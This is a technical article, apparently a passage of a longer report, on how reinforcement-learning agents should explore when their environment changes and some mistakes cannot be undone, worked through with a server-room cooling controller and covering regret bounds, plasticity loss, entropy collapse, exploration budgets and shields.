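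Bassman calls the feature experimental and gives no test results. Vowpal Wabbit's *Command line options* also marks the feature's settings as experimental. By default, it uses three models and a significance level of 0.05 for changing the champion. The release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms list fixes to the feature in versions 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9, including one to how it saved and reloaded models, but no work on it in 9.10. The library is still maintained, and version 9.11.2 was released on 7 March 2026 (Graham, 2026, *vowpalwabbit 9.11.2*). The feature may be neglected, though, so engineers who want to use it should check that their version still includes it and test it on recorded data.

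### A permanent floor

A floor under ε can reveal an improvement in an action the agent would otherwise never take, which neither the bonus nor the fresh models can do. It also needs no detector to start it. Several of Vowpal Wabbit's exploration methods use a constant rate of 5% by default. If the floor is too low, exploration is too slow to be useful. In the server room, 475 random choices at a floor of 1% would take 330 days.

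The best floor depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose that a change occurs every L decisions, that a random choice costs c on average, and that the outdated policy loses g per decision until the agent notices the change. If the agent has to try each of K actions n times to notice, this takes K × n/ε decisions. The loss per change is then:

ε × c × L + g × K × n/ε

The first term is the cost of exploring, and the second is the cost of noticing late. Their sum is smallest when:

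ε = √(g × K × n / (c × L))

For the controller, let g = 0.05, K = 5, n = 95 and c = 0.2, with a change every 180 days, so L is 25,920. The best floor is 6.8%. The controller detects each change after about 49 days and loses about 700 per change, compared with about 1,300 if it never detected the change. If changes came a quarter as often, the best floor would halve to 3.4%.

A minimum exploration rate cannot make up for a badly managed replay buffer. In the Jelly Bean World experiments, DQN kept ε at 5% and still failed to recover while its buffer was full of old examples.

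### How much exploration a changing environment demands

The same formula shows how the loss grows over a long run. If S changes occur in T decisions, L is T/S, and the total loss with the best floor is:

2 × √(g × K × n × c × S × T)

Quadrupling the number of changes therefore doubles the loss. Mathematicians have reached results of the same form without assuming a fixed gap or a known number of trials. In 2008, Garivier and Moulines studied bandit problems with abrupt changes, where the regret of a good method grows roughly as √(K × S × T), ignoring logarithmic factors. If S stays the same while T grows, the loss per decision still shrinks towards zero. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, S grows in proportion to T and so does regret, so the loss per decision does not shrink towards zero.

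Counting changes makes little sense when the environment drifts. A filter that clogs a little every hour changes thousands of times a year, although the total effect may be small. Besbes and colleagues (2014) therefore measure change with a variation budget, V. They take the largest change in any action's average reward from each decision to the next and add up these changes over all decisions. V is an upper limit on that sum. Steinparz and colleagues note that the 2014 analysis links this variation to the lowest regret any method can achieve.

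A simple calculation shows where the link comes from. Suppose the agent restarts every L decisions. In the worst case, learning afresh costs about √(K × L) each time, which adds up to T × √(K/L) over the whole run. Between restarts the agent's knowledge goes out of date, which costs at most about L × V in total. Frequent restarts increase the first cost and reduce the second. The two are equal when:

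L = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

and regret then grows as (K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If V becomes eight times as large, regret doubles and the best interval between restarts shrinks to a quarter.

Suppose the filter slowly clogs twice a year, a technician cleans it each time, and each clogging and each cleaning changes the average reward of one setting by 0.1. Then V is 0.4 for the year, and the formula gives a restart about every 4,400 decisions, or once a month. A full reset takes 32 days to decay, so the controller would hardly ever finish exploring. The formula shows how the loss grows as change becomes faster, but because it leaves out constant factors and assumes the worst possible drift, it is a poor guide to the right schedule for a particular room.

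Both approaches also require the designer to know S or V in advance. In 2021, Wei and Luo published MASTER, which was meant to achieve the best regret under either measure without this knowledge. It is hard to recommend, because Gerogiannis and colleagues have doubts about its proof and estimate that its detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes to react.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging for methods that react to evidence of change, such as the adaptive restarts of Nonaka and colleagues and the change tests of Gerogiannis and colleagues. But both groups worked in simulation, where the only harm from a restart is lost reward.

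For the cooling controller, the forced probes of setting 2 every four hours are a better exploration floor than random choices. Their exploration rate is 4.2%, less than the 6.8% calculated above, yet they reach 95 trials in a third of the time.

After a confirmed alarm, the engineers should raise the rate to 20% and split the extra trials between settings 2 and 4, the neighbours of the current choice, at loads where both are safe. The controller then needs 190 trials, which take about a week. It should compare the settings using only data from after the change, and return to the floor rate once it has those trials, whether or not it has found a better setting.

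## When more exploration does not restore learning

Suppose the controller has finished its week of extra trials and has 95 recent results for each of settings 2 and 4. If it keeps its estimates in a table and updates them with a constant step size, those results will change the estimates. But the engineers may have replaced the table with a neural network, for example to take in the load of every server. A network that has trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn from new data. If that happens, further exploration carries its usual risks and brings no improvement.

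Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this failure with a simulated four-legged robot. An agent that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to an otherwise identical agent with new random weights, which soon came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from it. In another task, an agent made no progress although about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal.

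*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. This differs from forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

### What changes inside the network

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. A common rule is:

output = max(0, weighted sum of the inputs)

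If the weighted sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the network's error, so training doesn't change those weights and the unit stays inactive.

Weights also tend to grow over long training. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 5 by only 0.2%. Finally, units can become alike. If 500 units all rise and fall together, the next layer gets little more information from them than from one.

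Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, observed all three changes in experiments that have become the standard demonstration. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder, so falling scores meant that the networks were losing their ability to learn. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

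Another experiment added new image classes five at a time and compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the older network's accuracy was 5% lower.

In a reinforcement learning task, a simulated ant had to walk while the floor's friction changed every two million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when friction stayed constant, its reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed.

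Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units during training. It tracks each unit's usefulness as follows:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

At long intervals, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest utility by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb the network's current behaviour. New units are exempt from replacement for a while because they start with a utility of zero. In the image experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also kept performance up in the ImageNet and ant tasks.

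### What newer studies confirm and revise

Language models show the same loss, though it is small. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, over and over. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, and the smallest declined first. With P parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, the decline began after about this many blocks of five billion tokens (words or parts of words):

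T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore means it can train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. The largest model had 314 million parameters, so the formula's prediction that a model with one billion parameters would decline after 1.8 trillion tokens is an extrapolation. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all the languages together from the start.

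The study also shows that engineers can't diagnose the problem by counting inactive units. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but learning kept getting worse. Average weight size was also an unreliable sign.

The danger may be smaller than the standard tests suggest for systems that change slowly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on randomly labeled images and repeatedly assigned new labels. When the labels changed all at once, the network's accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. This suggests that a slowly clogging filter would harm a network less than a series of sudden changes to the room.

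Some failures to learn have causes other than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped in the two harder tasks, but under the most difficult noisy conditions the main cause of failure was unstable value learning.

### When low exploration caused the damage

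In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of the ant's collapse. In this task, PPO draws the force at each joint from a normal distribution. The network sets the mean, and the standard deviation σ determines how much the agent explores. PPO adjusts σ as it learns and tends to shrink it.

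Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times and recorded σ. Reward and σ collapsed together, and the remedies that worked best also kept σ larger. They then ran standard PPO but made σ follow the course it had taken under L2 regularisation, and this alone gave comparable rewards. When they tested the final policies without random noise, continual backpropagation earned 20% less than either L2 regularisation or PPO with the imposed σ.

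They also prove that, under certain conditions, a small σ makes learning unstable. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times as large and curvature about a hundred times, so updates can overshoot at a learning rate that used to work. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. The stall is hard to interpret because the agent was exploring little and, at σ = 0.1, its learning rate would also have been a hundredth of the original.

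In a further test, the researchers trained policies for a simulated robot arm and then locked one of its joints. Agents whose σ they reset to 1 learned the changed task within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm, they scored 0.045, while agents that kept their old σ and got at most a small bonus for randomness scored about −0.01. The real-arm comparison used only one policy per method, but 30 simulated runs per method showed the same advantage. The 100 rounds took almost ten million simulated steps, and the cooling controller would need 187 years to make that many decisions.

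For agents of this kind, more exploration can therefore be the right fix even when the symptoms look like lost plasticity. The finding doesn't explain the results with images, where there is no σ. It also doesn't carry over directly to an ε-greedy Q-learning controller, because ε does not appear in its update formula.

### Resetting part of a network

If the problem is in the network itself, the engineers can give some of its layers new random weights. Nikishin and colleagues did this at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer, so the agent could relearn from its old experience. This is less drastic than a full restart, which also discards the data. On simulated control tasks, resets raised the typical score of one method from 501 to 656 and of another from 569 to 762. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, the agents performed much worse.

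Performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps in a task the agent had already mastered. The cooling controller takes three weeks to make 3,000 decisions. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the network on stored data after a reset before it acts again, so much of the relearning would happen before the controller resumed cooling the server room.

The drop in performance after a reset can also be dangerous. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested resets on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. A reset erased what the agent had learned about where not to go, and safety violations rose sharply until it had relearned this. Kim and colleagues therefore trained two agents and reset them alternately. Both agents propose an action, and the one that has gone longer without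 a reset estimates the reward and safety of each proposal. The system usually takes the action with the better estimates. This greatly reduced violations, but they remained possible because the system still occasionally takes the newly reset agent's action.

Plasticity injection avoids the sudden change in behaviour. As *FIRE* (2026) explains, it adds a new output section, or head, to the network in such a way that predictions are at first unchanged:

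prediction = old head (fixed) + new head (learning) − copy of the new head (fixed)

At the start, the last two terms cancel. As the new head learns, its output diverges from the fixed copy's, and the difference corrects the old prediction.

### Falling entropy in language-model training

Reinforcement learning of language models has a related problem, in which the network can still learn but its own training removes the variety it needs. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

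H = −(sum over all options of p × ln p)

where p is the probability of each option. The value exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. The cooling controller's five settings make a small example.

| Probabilities of the five settings | H | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 1.61 | 5 |
| 0.92 for the favourite, 0.02 for each other (ε = 0.1) | 0.39 | 1.48 |
| 0.992 for the favourite, 0.002 for each other (ε = 0.01) | 0.06 | 1.06 |

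For a language model, the options are the possible next tokens, and researchers average the entropy H over many positions in the model's answers. Training makes the tokens in successful answers more likely, which lowers entropy and makes later attempts more alike. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

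Many training methods compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce the better ones, so improvement stalls when attempts rarely use the right approach. If each attempt has a 10% chance of using it, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1%, at least one will do so only 0.8% of the time, and the model hardly ever gets a success to learn from.

A fall in entropy is not bad in itself, because reward usually rises at the same time. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs:

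R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the model's performance, and a and b are constants for the run. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so under this formula performance cannot rise above b − a. If the formula held for the search agent, the fall in entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up 65% of the improvement available at the start. But the formula describes runs without measures to protect entropy, so the ceiling does not necessarily apply to runs with them.

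The obvious repair is to raise the temperature at which the model picks its tokens, the counterpart of raising ε. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this postpones the collapse but doesn't prevent it, because entropy continues to fall throughout training. Other remedies change the training itself:

- **Asymmetric clipping.** The limit that PPO and its relatives place on each update holds rare tokens back. At 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise to about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. A higher upper limit gives rare tokens a better chance. At 28%, ten updates could take the rare token to about 0.12 instead of 0.06. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this prevents the collapse but not a later stall in performance.
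- **Adaptive entropy bonuses.** The developers add a reward for entropy, increase it when entropy falls below a target and reduce it when entropy is too high. The upper side matters because too much randomness drowns the learning signal in noise.
- **Resets of the reference model.** Many methods penalise a model for moving away from a fixed earlier version, the reference. This helps to preserve entropy but also restricts how far the model can improve. Developers can replace the reference with the current model from time to time. If entropy has already collapsed, however, the new reference has the same fault.
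- **Reweighting.** *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens from answers that did better than expected, and adjusts their weight during training.

These remedies apply during training, mostly on mathematics problems and similar tasks where a wrong answer wastes only computing time and the model can try the same question again. In a deployed system such as Cursor's, more varied attempts would also give users more bad suggestions.

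### The fresh-network test

If the controller uses a neural network, the engineers can also use Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the failing agent's data as a diagnostic. They can run it without changing anything in the real room.

1. They collect data from after the change, with enough trials of every setting they want to compare, and put the latest quarter aside for testing.
2. They copy the deployed network and create several fresh networks with the same structure but different random weights.
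3. They train all of them on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of updates. They also clear the training algorithm's memory of past updates, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did, so that it can't distort the comparison.
4. They measure each network's prediction error on the test data throughout training, since a network that has lost plasticity may still learn, only more slowly.

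| Copy of the old network | Fresh networks | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns poorly | Learn well | Lost plasticity | Reset or replace the network; don't raise exploration |
| Learns well | Learn well | The network is sound | Check the learning rate and whether old data crowd out new, as in Jelly Bean World |
| Learns poorly | Learn poorly | Too little data, a faulty reward or a missing sensor | Check the instruments, then explore more |
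| Learns well | Learn poorly | Earlier training still helps | Keep the network |

The data in step 1 must include trials of setting 2, because without them the test would not detect the effect of the cleaned filter. The 190 trials from the week of extra exploration may be too few to train a fresh network, so the engineers should repeat the test with the whole log, giving recent records more weight. For an agent like the ant, they should also try a copy of the old network with its σ restored, because that is an easier repair than a reset.

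The cooling controller can avoid loss of plasticity altogether if each nightly retraining starts from random weights, which takes little computation for such a small system. Dohare and colleagues note that retraining a large language model from scratch may cost millions of dollars, so its developers have much more reason to preserve plasticity.

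## Working out what exploration costs when a mistake is permanent

The fresh-network test may show that the controller's network is sound and that the controller needs more trials. The earlier calculations assumed that a random choice loses 0.2 units of reward, which covers only the energy that a poor setting wastes. If one trial in many thousands burns out the servers, that figure is far too low, and the exploration rates based on it are too high.

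### The assumption that the agent can recover

*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) sets out two assumptions behind most regret guarantees. The first is that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss from any one decision. The second is that the agent can always recover from a wrong action, which limits how long the loss lasts. Recovery is automatic in the bandit problem, and in a simulator, developers reset the agent after each episode. In other problems with many states, researchers usually assume that the agent can reach every state from every other.

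Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard recovery can be by the diameter, D. For each pair of states, they take the average number of decisions that the quickest policy needs to get from one to the other. D is the largest of these numbers. With S states, A actions and T decisions, the regret of their algorithm, UCRL2, grows at most as follows, apart from constant and logarithmic factors:

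D × S × √(A × T)

The formula includes D because one exploratory action can take the agent to a bad part of the environment, and getting back may take about D decisions. If the controller burns out the servers, it can never get back, so D is infinite and the formula gives no upper limit on the loss.

The guarantee is weak even when recovery is quick. If the controller could move between any two of its 500 states within two hours, D would be 12. The formula's bound would still not fall below T, the largest possible regret, until after 180 million decisions, or about 3,400 years.

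UCRL2 extends the optimism of UCB1 from single actions to whole environments. It finds the environments consistent with its data, picks the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it. This optimism depends on the agent being able to go back once it learns that an untried action is worse than estimated, which it can't do after a permanent mistake.

Some later work relaxes the assumption less than its titles suggest. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) deals with states the agent can never reach, such as a Breakout wall with a hole in the middle when the game starts with a solid wall. Optimistic algorithms keep trying to reach such states, and their regret grows linearly. The paper's algorithm stops trying after enough failed attempts. But it still requires that the agent can return to its starting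 state from anywhere it can go, which rules out traps. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) also rules out traps.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious form of the assumption. Some researchers compare the agent only with the best behaviour possible from its present situation. By that standard, a controller in a room full of burnt-out servers performs perfectly, because no setting could do better.

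### The chance of at least one permanent mistake

If each exploratory action has the same independent probability p of causing permanent damage, the chance of at least one such mistake in n exploratory actions is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the cooling controller, even though the engineers have blocked the weakest setting at full load. The controller makes 52,560 decisions a year.

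| Exploration during the year | Exploratory actions | Chance of a permanent mistake in one room | Rooms damaged out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 2,628 | 23% | 23 |
| 0.5% throughout | 263 | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| 0.5%, with four two-week bursts averaging 30% | 2,642 | 23% | 23 |

The four bursts cancel the whole benefit of the low rate. They last eight weeks in total, about 15% of the year, but contain 92% of the exploratory actions.

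If a company runs 100 such controllers at an exploration rate of 0.5%, each has only a 2.6% chance of damaging its room within the year, but the chance that at least one room is damaged is 93%. At a rate of 5%, damage to at least one room is practically certain.

A large fleet also has an advantage because its controllers can share what they learn, though this helps only to the extent that their rooms are alike. By the earlier estimate, a controller needs about 475 random choices to try all five settings often enough. If 100 controllers each did this separately, they would damage between four and five rooms on average. If they pooled their data, each would need only about five random choices, and the chance of any damage across the whole fleet would be 4.6%.

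### Where equal and independent risks mislead

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not need the risks to be independent. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened before. Applied to exploratory actions, this gives:

chance of a permanent mistake = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

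The result is never larger than p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. If the engineers can put an upper limit on each risk, they can add those limits to get an upper limit on the result.

The risks are likely to be highest in unfamiliar states. Suppose an exploratory action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing permanent damage in familiar states and a 1 in 1,000 chance in unfamiliar ones. If 9% of exploratory actions happen in unfamiliar states, the average is still about 1 in 10,000. But that share is probably higher when engineers raise the exploration rate, because they do so after something has changed and much of what the controller learned is out of date. Bonuses for novelty or surprise also steer it towards the least familiar states. If half of the exploratory actions in the four bursts happened in unfamiliar states, the yearly chance of damage would rise from 23% to 71%.

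Bursts also make long runs of exploratory actions more likely, which matters because heat builds up. At a constant 5%, the controller would take only exploratory actions for a whole hour about once in 1,200 years. With the four bursts, this would happen about six times a year, although the total number of exploratory actions is nearly the same.

In a fleet, one hidden flaw can affect every room. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator missed a danger common to all 100 rooms, which gives each exploratory action a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, and a 90% chance that there is no danger. The average risk per action is still 1 in 10,000. At an exploration rate of 0.5%, the chance of any damage in the fleet falls from 93% to 10%, but if the flaw exists, about 23 rooms burn out. The company should therefore let a few controllers explore first, so that it can learn from an accident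 in one room before the others are at risk.

The engineers can't safely measure p in the real room. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 exploratory actions without an accident. If p were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of an accident during that test would be 95%. So they have to estimate p from the physics of the room, a simulator, or records from similar rooms.

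### Why an agent that never stops exploring is in danger

Lowering the exploration rate reduces the risk in any one year, but the long-run risk depends on whether the total number of exploratory actions has a limit. If p stays at 1 in 10,000, a controller whose rate falls exponentially to zero, with about 1,000 random choices in all, has a 9.5% chance of ever causing permanent damage. With a floor of 1%, the chance passes 50% after 13 years and keeps rising towards certainty. It also approaches certainty under any schedule that meets Singh and colleagues' condition for reaching the best behaviour, which is that the exploration rates add up without limit. The 1/n schedule with c = 1 meets this condition, but the chance would take more than 3,600 years to reach 50%.

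Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. They consider agents that must cope with any environment a computer program could generate, including environments that change or contain traps. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the following difference shrinks to zero with probability 1:

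(best value achievable from the present situation) − (value the agent achieves from there)

This standard is modest, because an agent that has already fallen into a trap can still meet it. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning the agent's value never approaches the maximum that constant top rewards would give.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action, such as running setting 1 for three hours at full load. Suppose the agent has done this nine times and never does it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could behave identically until the tenth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it acts the same in both. In the second, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent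 that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must therefore make the tenth attempt and, by the same argument, every later one.

The rest of the argument uses the cumulative-risk formula. If each attempt has a probability of at least q of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − q)^N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to cause its own destruction. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best value only on average over time.

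"Incapacitated" is a misleading word for a narrow system such as a cooling controller, which is only made safer if it can't burn out the servers. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They have in mind advanced agents with wide powers, which would lose much of their ability if they lost access to every means of self-destruction.

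The theorem does not establish when the disaster would happen, and it does not cover agents whose designers can rule out some environments in advance. The engineers know, for example, that no cooling setting will produce perfect rewards forever once it has been used ten times, so the controller does not need to check for one.

It also doesn't apply to agents that settle for less than the best. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that weighs each trial against its likely benefit. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but has an even chance of never paying at all. At the start, trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the date will ever come is 1 in 103. Another attempt is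 then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops for good. It may miss a real improvement, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable when exploration is dangerous. They also show that an agent can aim to do at least as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

To stop in time, an agent needs some idea of which trials are dangerous, and in the Heaven or Hell problem it has none. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which credits the example to Hutter, describes two possible environments. In one, the first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the second action leads to a reward of 0 for ever. In the other, the actions are swapped.

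The agent must choose before it has any evidence, and its first choice determines all its later rewards. Whichever action it takes, its regret after T steps is 0 in one environment and T in the other. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is T/2 in both. A slower schedule doesn't help, because there is no safe trial to learn from. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar result for agents that don't know their reward function and can't learn it. In the worst case, every policy loses at least half of its value.

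Guarantees for such general environments therefore need a recoverability assumption. The assumption concerns two agents, one that behaves as badly as possible up to a certain time and one that behaves as well as possible. If both act optimally from then on, the difference between their expected future values must shrink towards zero as that time gets later. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls this assumption unavoidable for its regret guarantee.

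The controller would face the problem if a technician installed a cooling unit with two unlabelled modes, one of which drained the coolant. No choice of ε would help, but a manual, a test rig or a phone call to the manufacturer would. Plaut and colleagues list prior knowledge and outside help as the alternatives to assuming that mistakes can be undone. Most of the controller's choices are easier because the engineers know in advance that a stronger setting removes more heat.

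### An exploration budget

The engineers can use such knowledge to set an exploration budget, the number of exploratory actions they will allow in a given period. Under that budget, both the expected loss and the chance of disaster have to be acceptably low.

For the first test, they can extend the earlier formula for the best exploration floor. Let H be the cost of a permanent mistake. Each exploratory action then costs c + p × H on average instead of c. As before, g is the loss per decision from an outdated policy, L is the number of decisions between changes, and N is the number of trials needed to notice a change. With the best exploration rate, the loss per change is:

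2 × √(g × N × (c + p × H) × L)

Without exploration, the controller loses g × L. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if:

g × L > 4 × N × (c + p × H)

The second test limits the yearly chance of a permanent mistake to a level R that the owner accepts. For small risks, this allows about R/p exploratory actions a year.

Suppose one unit of reward is worth €1, a permanent mistake costs €200,000, and the owner accepts a 0.2% risk of such a mistake each year. The engineers compare choosing settings at random with testing only setting 2, at loads where they have good reason to think it is safe.

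| | Random choice among the settings | Probes of setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to notice a change (N) | 475 | 95 |
| Ordinary cost per trial (c) | €0.20 | €0.05 |
| Risk of permanent damage per trial (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected damage per trial (p × H) | €20 | €0.20 |
| Loss without exploration, for a change every 180 days (g × L) | €1,296 | €1,296 |
| Amount this loss must exceed | €38,380 | €95 |
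| Trials allowed per year at R = 0.2% | 20 | 2,000 |

Random choice fails both tests by a wide margin. Cutting the rate to 20 trials a year would keep the risk within the limit, but the controller would learn almost nothing because it needs 475 trials to detect a change. If the risk limit allows fewer trials than the experiment needs, the controller shouldn't start the experiment in the real room.

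Probing passes both tests. The best rate is about four probes a day, rather than the six suggested earlier. At that rate, the controller would detect a change after about 24 days, and the probes would have a 0.14% chance of causing permanent damage each year.

Both tests are necessary because the first treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain small loss. A company with thousands of rooms might accept that, but a huge loss might put the owner of a single room out of business.

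The engineers also have to decide which outcomes count as permanent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of AI agents that use software tools, distinguishing exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. It warns that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act on its own. In the server room, stronger cooling brings the temperature back down after a hot hour, but it doesn't undo the wear on the servers.

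### When failing to explore causes the damage

A fixed policy can also cause permanent harm. Suppose a worn pump means that setting 5 no longer cools any better than setting 4. The controller rarely needs setting 5, so its readings don't change. The fault will show up in the next heatwave, when the controller has no stronger setting left. If the controller ran setting 5 for ten minutes on a cool night, the weak effect would show up at once and a technician could repair the pump.

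Suppose the pump has a 10% chance of wearing out in a given half-year, and that if it does, there is a 2% chance that a heatwave ruins the servers before anyone notices. Without testing, the expected damage is 0.1 × 0.02 × €200,000 = €400. Weekly testing takes 26 trials, each with €0.50 of wasted energy and €0.20 of expected damage. The total is about €18, so not exploring is the riskier choice here.

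More generally, if each decision under an outdated policy has a probability h of causing permanent damage, g in the first test becomes g + h × H. Even the dangerous random choices in the table would then pass the test if keeping the old policy had at least a 17% chance of ruining the servers within the 180 days. But this holds only if exploration would reveal the danger. If setting 3 were slowly damaging the servers without affecting the reward, trying setting 4 would show only a higher energy bill, and the engineers would need an inspection or another sensor to detect the damage.

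The results depend on how often the room changes. The next table uses the costs and risks for probes of setting 2 and assumes that every change creates an improvement the controller would miss without exploring. Without exploration, the controller would lose about €2,630 a year.

| Time between changes | Best number of probes per day | Yearly loss with probing | Yearly chance of permanent damage |
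|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9 | €360 | 0.07% |
| 180 days | 3.9 | €710 | 0.14% |
| 30 days | 9.5 | €1,740 | 0.35% |
| 10 days | None | Probing would cost more than it saves | 0% |

The controller should explore more as changes become more frequent, but only up to a point. With these numbers, when changes come less than about 13 days apart, what it learns goes out of date before the benefits make up for the losses from exploring. The owner's risk limit takes effect earlier. With a change every 30 days, it allows only about five and a half probes a day instead of nine and a half. In a room that changes this fast, a sensor that detects the change directly is likely to be more worthwhile than more trials.

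Restarts are much harder to justify. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner give a version of UCRL2 for an environment that changes a known number of times, and its regret only doubles when there are eight times as many changes. But it restarts on a fixed timetable, and its guarantee requires the diameter to stay finite after every change. With three changes in a year of cooling decisions, it would restart more than 90 times. If each restart had a 1% chance of causing permanent damage while the controller relearned which settings to avoid, the chance of such damage during the year would be about 60%.

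The week of extra trials planned after an alarm is also a problem, because the routine probes already use 0.14 percentage points of the yearly 0.2% limit. If the change has made conditions less familiar, so that p rises to 1 in 100,000, the remainder covers fewer than 60 trials, but the plan requires 190. The engineers could suspend the routine probes for much of the year or ask the owner to accept more risk. To keep both the probes and the extra trials within the limit, they would have to make each trial safer.

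## Restricting where and how the agent may explore

The 190 extra trials planned after an alarm can together add at most 0.06 percentage points of risk, which is what remains of the owner's yearly limit. To stay within it, the engineers have to reduce the risk of permanent damage per trial from 10 in a million to 0.0006/190, or about 3 in a million. Restrictions on the trials must therefore prevent just over two-thirds of the accidents.

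Some restrictions need a model of how the room heats up. Others need only a signal when harm occurs, but the agent then learns what to avoid by causing some of it.

### Prohibited actions and shields

The simplest restriction is a list of prohibited actions, such as the weakest setting at full load. But a fixed list doesn't depend on what has happened so far. Setting 2 may be harmless in a cool room and dangerous in one that has been warming for an hour.

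A shield is a program that checks each action against a model of the environment before the agent takes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a safety rule and a deliberately rough description of what the environment can do. The algorithm treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the description allows. It finds every situation from which the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, and the shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those situations.

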